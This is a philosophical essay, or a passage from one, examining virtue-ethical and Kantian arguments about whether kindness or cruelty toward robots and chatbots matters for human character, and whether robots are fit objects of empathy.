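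Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, thinks the comparison with slavery can solve the problem it describes. He turns to the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who wrote that the law allowed a master to work a foreign slave relentlessly, but that a virtuous and wise master should share every dish with the slave, feed him first, speak to him calmly and listen to his complaints. Navon applies only the advice about manners to robots. The owner says "please" and "thank you" and does not shout at the robot or hit it.

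Navon also expects the idea of a servant to keep the owner from mistaking the robot for a real companion. An owner who began to make that mistake would have to conclude that he was holding a slave, and because he finds slavery repugnant, he would remember that the robot is a machine. Navon therefore values the ugliness of the word "slave", although he recommends "servant" for general use. He would rule out robot companions altogether, and he wants robots to object calmly when their owners abuse them.

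Navon acknowledges that owning slaves can corrupt the owner, quoting Frederick Douglass's account of a kind and pious woman who became fierce after she acquired him as a slave. Navon argues that she was ruined by the rule that she had to treat a slave as less than human, and that ownership without this rule need not have the same effect. This is hard to test against Douglass's story because the ownership and the rule came together. Not all of Maimonides' reasons for treating slaves mercifully transfer to robots. One, that master and slave were formed in the womb alike, concerns the slave's own dignity. The others, that people should imitate God's mercy and hope to receive it, depend less on who the servant is, so Navon can use them.

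The reminder may also fail with the owners who need it most, because a man who enjoys giving orders might like being told that he has a servant. Navon concedes that a user manual cannot prevent abuse. His advice to treat the robot as an end while remembering that it is an instrument also seems largely to restate the paradox as an instruction.

### Whether kindness to a robot shows virtue

Navon assumes that courtesy to a robot is virtuous, but Sparrow doubts it. He asks his readers to imagine someone who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and talks to it in a kind voice. He finds nothing in this to admire. He thinks people can show real vice, but not real virtue, in how they treat robots. He had not tested how many others share these two intuitions, though audiences at his talks often did, and he thinks people ought to judge this way whether or not they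 do.

He offers two explanations that support each other. One is that failure counts more against virtue than against vice. People judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, even when the would-be murderer is hopelessly incompetent. They give less credit for an attempt to help that fails, and if it never had a chance of working, they begin to doubt that the person meant to help. So cruelty to a robot is still cruelty even though it never hurts the robot, but the fact that kind treatment never helps the robot counts against calling it kindness.

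The other explanation depends on practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the ability to see what a situation calls for and how to bring it about. Aristotle held that every virtue requires it. Kindness aims at a creature's welfare, and a practically wise person knows that robots have none. Someone who directs kindness at a robot therefore lacks the understanding that real kindness requires. Vices require no such understanding, so confusion doesn't prevent a person from being cruel.

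Sparrow allows some exceptions. A person who reasonably mistakes a robot dog for a real one may show real kindness to it. Someone who winces at the sight of a man kicking a robot dog may do so out of concern for dogs, which would be evidence of a kind disposition. This second exception is more generous than Sparrow's summary of his view, which allows virtue only when the person is reasonably mistaken. The exception would cover the pang many people felt at the picture of hitchBOT without its head. It probably would not cover a decision to sit with a robot every evening in order to feel tender, because Sparrow thinks seeking out such feelings confuses a representation with the real thing.

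But people often treat representations tenderly without any confusion. A widower who kisses his wife's photograph knows that it is paper, but the kiss still expresses love for her. Sparrow finds it difficult to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs, though this is easier to see if the robot is modelled on a dog that the owner has lost. In his own case of the two butlers, beating the black robot is racist because of whom it represents. If mistreating a robot can express contempt for the people it represents, then treating one kindly should be able to express affection for them. This argument applies only to robots that represent a particular individual or group, and many robots represent neither.

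Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether observers share Sparrow's intuition. They wrote 40 short stories in which people's behaviour towards robots ranged from very bad to very good. Each of 146 adults in the United States read four stories, rated how virtuous the person was and then rated how permissible the behaviour was. If Sparrow's intuition were common, participants should have marked bad behaviour down more than they marked good behaviour up, but the curve that best fitted their ratings was symmetrical.

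This is only weak evidence against Sparrow. Answers to the three questions that measured permissibility were inconsistent, with a reliability of 0.288, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Permissibility is also a poor measure of kindness. Patting a robot dog is no more permissible than walking past it, so people who rank acts by permissibility may never consider the question that interests Sparrow. Even if a clear majority disagreed with him, the majority could be wrong.

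### Coeckelbergh's reply

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue*, disputes the asymmetry on several grounds. If people are quick to blame and slow to praise, he says, they should start praising those who are kind to robots. He also argues that vice requires knowledge. To do wrong deliberately, a person has to know what he is doing, how to do it and why it is bad. So if ignorance of what robots are like prevents virtue, it should prevent vice too.

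Sparrow could grant that a cruel person needs some knowledge. The man with the baseball bat knows how to make the robot dog cower. But he doesn't need a correct idea of anyone's good, and a kind person does seem to need one. Coeckelbergh's objection is stronger if we remember that most people who are kind to robots are not ignorant about them. Inger may know that the robot in the common room feels nothing when she says good night to it, and the man who tortures a robot for pleasure usually knows the same. Both are pretending. If his pleasure in pretended suffering is evidence of cruelty, her pleasure in pretended comfort should be at least weak evidence of kindness. Sparrow in fact admits that kindness to a robot is "some evidence of a kind disposition", though he denies that it is an exercise of the virtue, so the remaining asymmetry between cruelty and kindness is smaller than his slogans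 suggest.

Coeckelbergh's best-known comparison is with pilots, who learn to fly real aircraft in simulators. In the same way, he argues, a person could practise kindness on a robot today in order to be kind to people tomorrow. That person would have a sensible goal and would know how to reach it, so she would not lack practical wisdom. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who says that such practice is impossible, but Sparrow doesn't say this. He accepts that people might become kind by practising with robots and maintains only that the practice is not yet kindness, much as an hour in a simulator takes no passengers to Boston. Sparrow is mostly making an expressive claim and Coeckelbergh is mostly answering with a formative one. (Sparrow invites the confusion when he writes that dreams of virtue "cannot make us virtuous".)

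The comparison with flight simulators also has a weakness as a claim about how character is formed. Simulators teach people to fly because they behave like aircraft, especially in that a mistake can bring the simulated aircraft down. Much of kindness consists in finding out what another person wants, being wrong about it and putting up with the answer. A robot that responds happily to whatever its user does would be a poor way to learn this, because it never shows users that they were wrong.

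Coeckelbergh also complains that Sparrow brings back the question of what the robot is like inside, which virtue ethics was supposed to avoid. If kindness is real only when the recipient can benefit, we have to answer that question before we can say whether someone has been kind to a robot, and Coeckelbergh asks who has the authority to answer it. He notes that men in power have often been wrong about the needs of those they excluded. This is a fair warning about robots whose nature is in doubt, but it has less force once we assume that the robot has no welfare. Virtue ethics can consistently hold that some virtues, such as generosity, need a recipient.

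Elsewhere Coeckelbergh looks beyond the single user. He takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that people learn virtues in shared practices with a history, and from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea that people acquire bodily habits, often without anyone intending it. A child who kicks a robot may have learned to kick at home, at school or at the football club. On this view the kick is evidence about more than the child, and a ban on kicking robots would not change the source of the habit. Similarly, if Inger's good night continues a lifetime of saying good night to people, it belongs to a good practice whether or not the robot is a fit recipient, but its value then comes from the practice among people.

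### Manners towards chatbots

Much of the recent discussion concerns chatbots, which raise the same questions about character as social robots and which far more people deal with every day. Sparrow thinks that kindness to a machine is at best morally neutral, but Miyahara and Shimizu think that sincere compassion for a chatbot counts against a person. Their example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who in 2022 believed the language model LaMDA's claim to be a person with feelings. They argue that compassion, like other virtues, can go too far, and that a wise person would have first considered how those words were produced. LaMDA generated the claim after Lemoine had suggested to it that it was sentient, and another model, when asked what it was like to be a squirrel, similarly generated the answer that it was very exciting.

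Their criticism applies to people who believe the machine, or who respond as if they did, but not obviously to someone who says "please" to a chatbot. *Should we be polite to AIs* (2026), a virtue-ethical blog post, describes its writer doing this at work and wondering whether it was just a Canadian habit, like thanking bank machines. Politeness is a better candidate than kindness for a virtue that people can show to machines, because it is partly a matter of following convention, which someone can do without supposing that the other party benefits.

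However, some courtesy to machines may harm the courteous person. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that people who treat chatbots as they treat fellow moral agents can fail to respect themselves, because a chatbot cannot respect them in return. A habitual "please" seems too slight to count as such a failure, but an anxious apology to a chatbot for taking up its time might.

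The opposite worry is about rudeness. In *Rudeness Without Reckoning*, Pittinsky (2025) admits to barking orders at chatbots and to "a bloated sense of (digital) dominion", which is close to the entitlement that Cappuccio and colleagues fear. Yet real rudeness seems to be rare. In the 250,000 conversations analysed in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), users were rude in 0.9 per cent, polite in 5.6 per cent and blunt in 81.5 per cent, where being blunt meant giving terse commands and not acknowledging the replies. If bluntness to a machine expressed a vice, most users would have that vice. More plausibly, they are typing as they would into a search box, and their bluntness expresses nothing about their character. A count of conversations cannot show whether years of bluntness could form a habit.

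People also seem able to approve of courtesy without thinking that the machine deserves it. In the survey *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable* (2025), participants rated 20 ways of treating AI systems. Among the most acceptable was a business requiring employees to be as courteous to AI systems as to human colleagues. Participants also found it widely acceptable to delete a personal AI that expressed feelings and asked its owner not to "kill" it. Virtue ethicists who base their case on the user's character could accept both judgements, though Cappuccio and colleagues would probably also consider how the owner felt while deleting the AI.

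### What the agent would gain

If Sparrow is right, the argument from character gives people a reason not to be cruel to robots, but no reason to be kind to them. The nephews who want to smash their uncle's companion robot for fun should leave it alone, for their own sake as well as his. But the argument gives nobody a reason to say good night to a robot, and Poul, who ignores it, does as well as Inger. Since it permits indifference, the argument probably supports less than defenders of moral concern for robots hoped.

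Even the reason to refrain from cruelty is weaker than it looks. Suppose the man who beats his robot dog decides to stop. If the beatings only expressed his cruelty, he is as cruel as before and has merely stopped showing it. The expressive claim gives other people grounds to criticise him, but it doesn't explain what he gains by stopping. A virtue ethicist might answer that an evening of cruelty is a bad way to spend part of one's life, so he gains at least a better evening, but that is a small benefit. He gains a better character only if the formative claim is true, so that indulging his cruelty strengthens it and resisting it weakens it.

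Sparrow wanted to avoid the psychological claim that dealings with robots shape how people treat one another, but the first-person benefit depends on it. If the claim is true, it should also support the case for kindness. He accepts that there may then be good reason to build robots that encourage "kindness", though he uses the word only in quotation marks.

People might also be harmed without being cruel to anything. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls one such harm moral deskilling, by analogy with the craftsmen who lost their skills when machines took over their work. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, defines it as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Cappuccio and colleagues think social robots could cause it, because they offer their users unconditional acceptance and require none in return. A woman who lives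 with such a robot and is always kind to it might still become less patient with people, because she so seldom needs to be patient with the robot.

Being nicer to the robot would not help her, because it never tries her patience. She needs to spend more time with people who do. A robot that argued back, as Navon recommends, might give her a little practice at being patient if she did not switch it off.

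## Kantian arguments from duties to oneself and to other people

The argument from character gives the man who beats his robot dog a reason to stop, but it doesn't clearly oblige him to. If he doesn't care about becoming a better person, a virtue ethicist can tell him little more than that he is missing something. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that people owe nothing to animals but still act wrongly when they are cruel to them, and several writers on robots have borrowed his explanation of why.

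### Kant's old dog

Kant held that people have duties only to beings who can reason and act on principles, which on earth means human beings. He accepted that animals suffer, but he did not think this gave them a claim on anyone. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as his students' notes, he considers a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. The man breaks no duty to the dog, since the dog "cannot judge". But he damages the humanity he ought to show to other people, because anyone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kant illustrates this with a series of engravings by William Hogarth in which a child's cruelty to animals leads by stages to murder. He adds that English butchers and doctors did not sit on juries because they were used to death. He thought kindness has the opposite effect, and he praised the philosopher Leibniz for putting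 a tiny worm back on its leaf after observing it.

Kant returned to the subject in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) identifies section 17 of its second part, the Doctrine of Virtue, as the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant authorised himself. He writes there that cruelty dulls people's compassion for animals' suffering, and so gradually destroys a natural predisposition that helps them behave morally towards one another. The lectures make a similar argument, but here Kant treats cruelty as a breach of a person's duty to himself. He holds that even gratitude to an old horse or dog is a duty *regarding* the animal, which people mistake for a duty *to* the animal.

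Kant therefore has two arguments. The first is that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes a person more likely to mistreat other people. The second is that people owe it to themselves to preserve a feeling that morality depends on. Writers on robots often treat these as one argument, but they lead to different conclusions about a man who will spend the rest of his life alone on an island with an old dog. If he torments the dog, he does nothing wrong according to the first argument, because he will never meet anyone he could mistreat, but he still wrongs himself according to the second.

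One might object that the man on the island has no use for his compassion, because Kant values it for the sake of dealings with other people. Kant would probably answer that the man may need it someday, just as he thinks people should not let their talents rust because their reason may need them someday. This answer is less convincing if nobody will ever rescue the man. So the second argument is about the agent, but it still depends partly on other people. It needs less evidence than the first, though, because it only has to show that cruelty dulls compassion, not that the cruel person goes on to hurt anyone.

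Neither argument, as Kant wrote it, covers robots. In the lectures he says that animals' acts matter when they are analogous to human acts and "spring from the same principles". A robot dog's whimper is analogous to a real one, but it does not spring from pain. Section 17 is about compassion for suffering, and the robot does not suffer. Kant also thinks, in that section, that a taste for destroying beautiful lifeless things, such as crystals, breaches a duty to oneself because it weakens people's ability to love something without wanting to use it. A duty of this kind does not require a recipient with feelings. But crystals and plants are products of nature, while people buy robots to use them. To extend the argument about the dog to robots, we have to assume that people respond with compassion to the look of suffering even when they know that nothing is suffering.

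### Darling's case for legal protection

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, is the best-known defender of this extension. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asks whether the law should give companion robots limited protection, modelled on animal abuse laws. She sums up Kant's view as "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons", and says that this extends logically to robotic companions. She also ran workshops in which groups of people spent about 45 minutes with Pleos, robot baby dinosaurs. The participants were uncomfortable and resisted when she told them to punish the Pleos, and all of them refused to destroy the robots when told to, though they believed that the robots felt nothing.

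Darling's summary of Kant could support either of his arguments, since he thinks it is bad to become inhumane even if nobody else suffers. But she is arguing for a law, and in a short essay on the same proposal she hopes that protecting robots will encourage adults and children to behave in ways that most people regard as right, or that at least make living together more agreeable. These are mainly benefits to other people, so she is using the argument from duties to others. The argument from duties to oneself would be a poor basis for a law anyway, because Kant held that nobody else may enforce those duties.

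Darling also has an argument that does not depend on Kant. In Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), she argues that if society protects animals because people are attached to them, whatever the animals' capacities, it could protect social robots for the same reason. This would spare the feelings of people who love robots, but it has no bearing on whether loving robots is good for them.

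### Flattery's version of the argument

Flattery (2023), in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, gives the most careful statement of the argument that Darling made popular. (A being is sentient if it can feel pleasure and pain.) In slightly different words, it runs:

1. People who regularly mistreat robots that look and act sentient become more likely to mistreat human beings.
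2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to mistreat human beings.
3. So people ought to avoid mistreating robots that look and act sentient.

In this argument, mistreating a robot means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status. The conclusion is broader than the first premise, which is only about people who mistreat robots regularly. Whoever wrecked hitchBOT, for example, may never have touched another robot, in which case the premise wouldn't apply to them. Flattery assumes the second premise and focuses mostly on the first. The argument doesn't use Kant's duty to oneself.

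Some critics object that the comparison with animals fails because animals suffer and robots do not. Flattery correctly replies that, on Kant's view, cruelty to a dog is wrong because of its effect on the person who sees the suffering and ignores it, not because of the suffering itself.

Sweeney (2022) makes a better objection in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*. People believe that a dog whimpers because it is in pain, but they do not believe this of a robot, so someone who gets used to smashing robots is not getting used to hurting things he takes to be sentient. Flattery answers that people's moral reactions depend more on what they see than on what they believe. He cites Darling's workshops, the outcry over hitchBOT, and experiments in which people were more reluctant to hit or switch off a robot if it simulated intelligence and emotion.

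This evidence shows that people can feel for a robot they know is not sentient. The first premise also requires that people who override this feeling with robots will come to feel less for human beings. Surgeons learn to cut into patients without flinching, and few people now think that this training makes them callous at home, although Kant might have barred them from juries. Flattery admits that he knows of no study that links mistreating robots to mistreating people.

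Flattery takes another objection from Sparrow's work on the "rape" of robots. Perhaps abusing a robot affects how a man treats women only if the robot represents a woman to him. If so, someone who avoids thinking of living beings while he smashes robots has nothing to worry about. Flattery replies that if people react morally to robots without representing a living being at all, the objection rests on a false principle. If they represent one automatically, without being aware of it, trying not to think of living beings will not help.

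Other philosophers object on the robot's behalf. Gunkel, for example, argues that Darling would protect robots only for our sake, which makes them mere instruments. Flattery replies that the argument assumes robots are not "others" in any morally relevant sense, so there is nobody to use as an instrument. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* raises a similar objection to Kant's view of animals, which implies that people who are cruel to an animal wrong themselves and not the animal. This is hard to accept about a dog, which is plainly the one that gets hurt, but much easier to accept about a robot without welfare, so in this respect Kant's argument suits robots better than the animals he wrote it for.

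Flattery also asks whether the argument justifies new laws. Ordinary property law would not be enough, because the argument applies even to people who smash their own robots. The limits of such new laws are harder to set. Drinking and stressful jobs such as police work may also lead people to treat one another badly, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. Flattery takes this worry seriously, and says only that the law could protect the most lifelike robots without banning everything else that carries a risk.

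In the end, Flattery doubts that rights are the best remedy. If lifelike robots endanger people by inviting abuse, manufacturers could make fewer of them, a principle he calls "Minimize Sentient Appearance". Kant had no such choice about dogs, which already existed. A transparent panel that shows a robot's circuits would not satisfy the principle, because people may react to a lifelike robot even when they can see that it is a machine. He allows exceptions, such as for a robot that can provide some important kind of health care only if it seems alive.

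If Flattery is right, gentleness towards robots is a second-best remedy for a risk that people could have avoided creating. The argument also supports only a duty not to mistreat robots. Poul may keep using the care-home robot as a coat stand, since hanging a coat on it is not mistreatment.

We could rebuild the argument on Kant's duty to oneself. People who regularly mistreat lifelike robots dull their own compassion, and they owe it to themselves not to do that, so they should not mistreat such robots. The claim that mistreating robots dulls compassion is easier to establish than Flattery's first premise, because people with duller compassion may still behave well. It is harder to show that people owe it to themselves to protect their compassion, because it is not obvious that people can owe themselves anything.

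### Fiction, attachment and doubt

Sweeney thinks that animals are the wrong comparison. She sees a social robot as a machine with a fictional character laid over it, which the designers suggest and the users fill in. When people pity a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa, they pity a character who wants to get out. Their pity is real, but it is like the tears people shed in a cinema and laugh about a few minutes later. She doubts that the distress of watching someone damage a robot lasts any longer. Feelings for robots can last, since some Japanese owners held funerals for their AIBO robot dogs. But those owners had lived with their robots and were not just watching a stranger break one.

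Sweeney mainly argues against legislation. She points out that millions of people, including children, watch boxers hurt each other, and that new rules might hold back useful machines such as PARO, a robot seal for people with dementia. These are good reasons for legislators to wait for better evidence, but they do not excuse the man who beats his robot dog. Sweeney herself remarks that teaching a child to destroy his teddies in sacrificial ceremonies would be legal but not good parenting. Harm to the teddies cannot explain why, but the effect on the child's compassion might, and that is close to what worried Kant.

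Coeckelbergh tries to show that a robot can have "indirect moral standing" because of how human beings relate to it. He thinks that any one of four conditions is enough:

- Other people would see anyone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to human beings.
- Somebody is attached to the robot.
- Somebody plays or works with the robot, and the activity is worth continuing.
- Somebody seriously doubts whether the robot has moral standing of its own.

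Only the first argument concerns the character of the person who might mistreat the robot, and Coeckelbergh makes it depend partly on how other people judge that character. The second and third protect whoever loves or needs the robot. Inger's fondness for the robot in the common room gives Poul a reason not to break it, but he would have the same kind of reason not to break her late husband's clock. Coeckelbergh compares robots with a blind person's dog, though the argument would work as well for a white cane. He accepts that such arguments can apply to any object, but thinks they give robots more standing than other objects because people respond more strongly to robots.

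The fourth condition is less indirect than Coeckelbergh suggests. People who spare a robot in case it matters in its own right are concerned about the robot. This is a sensible precaution when the facts are in doubt, and Coeckelbergh would extend it to an octopus if we were unsure what it feels. But the precaution does not apply once we assume that the robot has no welfare.

### When respect for a machine conflicts with self-respect

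So far the duty to oneself has been a reason to treat robots more gently. Van der Rijt and colleagues use a duty to oneself for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue against treating chatbots as equals. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People have dignity, which is their standing as members of a community of moral agents, and they have a duty to themselves to respect it.
2. To respect someone's standing is, in part, to accept that he or she can make demands on you. If you are standing on a man's foot, he does not have to persuade you that the world would be better if you moved. He can simply tell you to get off.
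3. This kind of respect has to be mutual, because only another moral agent can understand such a demand and respond to it.
4. People who grant this authority to something that cannot recognise their own standing in return are submitting to it.
5. Chatbots cannot recognise anyone's standing, however polite their output is, because they lack moral attitudes.
6. So people who treat chatbots as fellow moral agents fail to respect themselves.

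They illustrate the fourth step with Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make consul. Having to take the horse's "advice" seriously would have humiliated the senators. Similarly, thanking a toaster as a joke is harmless, but not if someone insists that you do it and sound as if you mean it. Van der Rijt and colleagues would therefore presumably object to employers requiring their staff to be courteous to AI systems.

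Van der Rijt and colleagues have no objection to plain commands, such as a request for the weather forecast. They do object when people ask a chatbot for advice on how to divide their time between work and family, because such advice takes moral judgement, which chatbots lack. They consider companion chatbots the worst case, because their whole purpose is to be treated as friends or lovers. They grant that such companions may relieve loneliness, but reply that people who put their interests above their dignity fail to respect themselves in just the way the argument describes.

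Kant had similar worries. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he also tells people not to flatter or beg, and not to grovel even before heavenly things. In the lectures he says trying to deal with spirits is beneath human dignity, because we know nothing about them and can have no contact with them.

The fourth step, however, needs qualifying. A mother who speaks respectfully to her baby gets no recognition in return, but she does not lower herself. Van der Rijt and colleagues could reply that she is caring for the baby without accepting its authority. That seems right, but then the argument applies only when people defer to a machine, and much concern for robots involves no deference.

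Showing compassion for something usually doesn't involve accepting its authority. Someone who picks up a bird with a broken wing does not accept that the bird may give him orders. People can likewise pity a robot, or treat it as a moral patient in Balle's sense, without treating it as a moral agent. Van der Rijt and colleagues count small acts of kindness as one way people acknowledge one another's standing, so they might be suspicious of a kind word to a robot. But people speak kindly to dogs every day without mistaking the dogs for equals.

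Compassion can still become demeaning if it goes too far. Van der Rijt and colleagues give the example of someone who stops saving for retirement to buy luxury food and toys for pets. If Inger missed her granddaughter's wedding because the robot would be alone in the dark, she would be valuing herself and her granddaughter too little. Saying good night to the robot is more like jokingly thanking the toaster, as long as nobody makes her say it.

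The argument has even less force against people who merely refrain from cruelty, because they can consistently refuse to torture robots and also refuse to take orders from them. The man who stops beating his robot dog need not think that it had a right to be spared, just as people who leave a window unbroken are not deferring to the window. Suppose his robot objects, as Navon recommends. If he stops because he thinks the robot is entitled to tell him to, he is obeying something that has no authority over him. But if the objection only makes him notice what he is doing, he can heed it as he would a warning light on a dashboard, without losing self-respect.

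### What a duty adds to a benefit

If being gentler would merely benefit the man with the robot dog, he would be free to decline the benefit. A duty to himself would not depend on whether he wanted it. If Kant's second argument applies to robots, the man acts wrongly even if he says he is content to become less compassionate.

A duty to oneself may not be binding, because a creditor can cancel a debt, and a man who is both creditor and debtor should be able to release himself. Kant addresses this difficulty when he discusses suicide. He mentions the legal maxim that no injustice is done to the willing, and answers that nobody can have the authority to withdraw from all obligation. This answer suits suicide, which he describes as destroying the subject of morality. It suits a man's treatment of a robot dog less well, because he wants to release himself from only one obligation. A Kantian could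 reply that he is not free to throw away his compassion because he will need it to do his duty to others, but then the duty to himself depends partly on other people.

Kant's readers also disagree about how strict the duty not to harden oneself is. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* connects section 17 with perfect duties to oneself, which leave a person no choice about whether to comply. Flattery thinks the duty is, strictly speaking, imperfect, which gives people some choice about how and when they fulfil it. On this reading, the man might be allowed to kick his robot dog occasionally if he kept his compassion alive in other ways, for instance by looking after a real dog.

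On either reading the duty covers much less than Balle wanted to defend. It may forbid cruelty to robots, but it does not require anyone to care for them, since people have plenty of chances to exercise compassion on one another. Inger can stop saying good night to the robot whenever she likes, because at worst she will miss it. But if the man's beatings really do dull his compassion, he cannot justify going back to them by saying that he does not mind the effect.

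## The objection that robots are not proper objects of empathy

The earlier arguments, based on Løgstrup, Aristotle or Kant, take people's feelings for robots as given and focus on how those feelings affect the people who have them. A more basic objection is that a robot is the wrong kind of thing to feel for. On this view, pity for hitchBOT is like the fear of someone who mistakes a garden hose for a snake. The fear is real, but there is no danger, and the sensible response is to look again and calm down.

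The objection has a metaphysical, an epistemic and a moral version. The metaphysical version is that empathy needs a feeling or a point of view to share, and a robot has neither. The epistemic version is that people feel for machines because they mistake them for something more like themselves. The moral version is that being moved by a machine is sentimental, and that people ought to see the world as it is. A reply to one version may not answer the others. For example, even if people can empathize with robots without any false belief, they may still be sentimental.

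### No point of view to share

In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) argues on metaphysical grounds that ChatGPT cannot be an object of empathy under any of three standard accounts of empathy. She means the argument to cover anything that lacks beliefs, values and interests.

On the most familiar account, people empathize when they feel what another feels, or at least respond to it. ChatGPT has no emotions, so it has no feelings to share or respond to. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a second account, on which empathizing means understanding what others value in the particular way they value it. Currie imagines Sarah, an environmental activist on the Californian coast, who has to choose between staying with the people she cleans beaches with and leaving to study law. To empathize with her, her friends have to see why this beach and these people matter to her, not just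 that she values community and justice, as most people do. They also have to put aside their own opinion of law school. Nobody can empathize with ChatGPT in this way, because nothing matters to it.

The third account is about grasping what another believes. ChatGPT reliably answers that Paris is the capital of France, but Currie argues that belief takes more than consistent answers. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, someone who really believes that women are as intelligent as men will not be surprised when a woman makes an intelligent remark. Currie finds no such connections between ChatGPT's answers and the rest of its behaviour. She concludes that it has no point of view, which she defines as a unified and coherent outlook that changes with experience. People feel that they are empathizing because the machine triggers their usual habits of perspective-taking,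 and the outlook they find in it is their own. Young children similarly ascribe a goal to a box that moves towards a target.

If we assume that a robot has no welfare, Currie's result follows from the first two accounts, because nothing can hurt or matter to such a robot. It does not follow from the third. A delivery robot that has lost track of its position may behave as if it were in the kitchen when it is in the corridor. A nurse who works out why it keeps turning into the wall has understood something about how the robot represents its surroundings, whether or not we call that a belief. Currie's case against machine beliefs also rests partly on things that particular versions of ChatGPT could not do, such as judging whether a tactless remark was intentional. Language models have improved too quickly for that to be a safe basis for a general claim about machines. But whether machines have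 beliefs matters little here, because the nurse can understand the robot without feeling sorry for it. People who pitied hitchBOT, by contrast, supposed or imagined that things had gone badly for it.

Currie also allows an exception that weakens her argument. She accepts that people can empathize with fictional characters, since readers can imagine a character's goals from what the author has told them. But Anna Karenina has no feelings, so if readers can empathize with her, a robot's lack of feelings cannot by itself prevent people from empathizing with it. Currie could answer that Anna has a coherent outlook within the novel, while ChatGPT will adopt whatever outlook its users ask for. This distinction is fair, but some social robots are like Anna in this respect. HitchBOT had a cheerful manner, a history and one plain goal, to reach San Francisco, so its followers could easily imagine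 what it would have wanted.

### The comparison with fiction

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn offered an early account of how people can feel for things they know to be lifeless. She suggested that when people see such a thing do or undergo something, they imagine seeing a human being do or undergo it. Someone who watches a robot stumble, for example, imagines watching a person stumble. This would explain why people still feel for the robot when they know it is lifeless, since they can imagine what they do not believe. Balle's claim that people "imaginatively perceive" feelings in a robot is much the same idea.

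Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I*, quotes Misselhorn and develops the comparison with fiction. She uses "empathy" for grasping another's perspective, which need not involve caring about the other. Some philosophers think that people do this by applying a rough theory of how minds work, others that they simulate the other's situation in their own minds, and others that they fit the other into a story. The phenomenologists, who study experience as people live it, think that we can see another's sadness directly in a face. This last view is the hardest to apply to robots, because a robot has no sadness to see. Schmetkamp answers that film audiences overcome the same difficulty. A character on the screen expresses a perspective without having one, but the audience attends to the character as if the perspective were real, and people can do the same with a robot.

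One relevant difference between robots and characters in a novel is that a robot is in the room and responds. A reader may decide that Hamlet is secretly enjoying himself, and Hamlet cannot respond, but a care robot can keep telling a patient to take her medicine. Schmetkamp thinks this makes robots better partners for empathy than fictional characters, because people and robots can build a shared history.

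A novelist supplies hundreds of pages of a character's memories and motives, while a robot may come with only a name and a few phrases. Schmetkamp replies that robots at least perceive their surroundings and act in them, so they have a minimal perspective, which Hamlet lacks outside the play. This is true, but it gives us little reason to pity robots, since a security camera also has a view of its surroundings and nobody pities it for that.

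People choose to read novels, but Wales (2020), in *Empathy and Instrumentalization*, points out that empathy for a lifelike robot arises whether or not they want it to. Wales therefore prefers the philosopher Josh Redstone's description of this empathy as a "perceptual illusion". In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

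Make-believe involves no error, because nobody takes the story as fact, whereas an illusion makes something false seem true, even to people who know it is false. Both probably occur with robots. The viewer in Yang and colleagues' experiment who was hurt by the spider video, and could not explain why, seems to have experienced something like an illusion. An owner who gives "treats" to a robot dog is playing make-believe. In both cases people take up the robot's apparent point of view without believing that it has one. Currie might call this imagined empathy, but the experience is possible whatever it is called.

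The comparison with fiction gives less support to moral concern. A reader who weeps for Anna Karenina owes her nothing, and a man who climbed onto the stage to save Desdemona would have misunderstood the play. Inger's requests on behalf of the care-home robot can still make sense as part of a game, just as it makes sense for a child to put a doll to bed. But the child does not expect firefighters to rescue the doll before a baby. The game gives people reasons to act in certain ways only while they want to play.

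### Identifying with an artefact

People usually know when they are pretending, but the epistemic objection is that with machines many people do not know, or lose track. In *Just an Artifact*, Bryson and Kime (2011) trace this confusion to the source of moral obligation in general. They argue that people feel obliged to those with whom they identify, first themselves and their families, then their neighbours and others they recognise as having something in common with them. This feeling of obligation is useful because if only the fear of punishment kept people from crime, a large part of the population would have to join the police. But because it depends on a feeling of likeness, a misleading likeness can produce a misplaced sense of obligation.

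Bryson and Kime argue that machines mislead people for a historical reason. Animals are the things most like us, so people who wanted to feel special defined humanity by what animals seemed to lack, such as language, mathematics and reason. When computers began to show signs of these abilities, people recognised themselves in the machines and assumed that the machines shared the rest of human nature, including the desire for power. Yet the program of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had no representation of power except, perhaps, the values it gave to pieces and positions.

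Bryson and Kime see two dangers in this over-identification. People may take a machine for a member of society and so misjudge what it can do, or they may give it too much weight when its claims seem to compete with those of human beings. Bryson and Kime still think that a machine that preserves part of a culture deserves the respect that people owe to libraries, books and works of art. Since people can copy a program, nobody should have to choose between saving it and saving a life. Bryson and Kime hope that children will one day tell an artificial companion from a friend as easily as they tell a painted portrait from one.

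This explanation works best for machines that talk. But people also feel sorry for the Boston Dynamics dog, which does not speak, and for a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa, which shows no mathematical ability. Movement and a resemblance to animals seem to matter at least as much as language.

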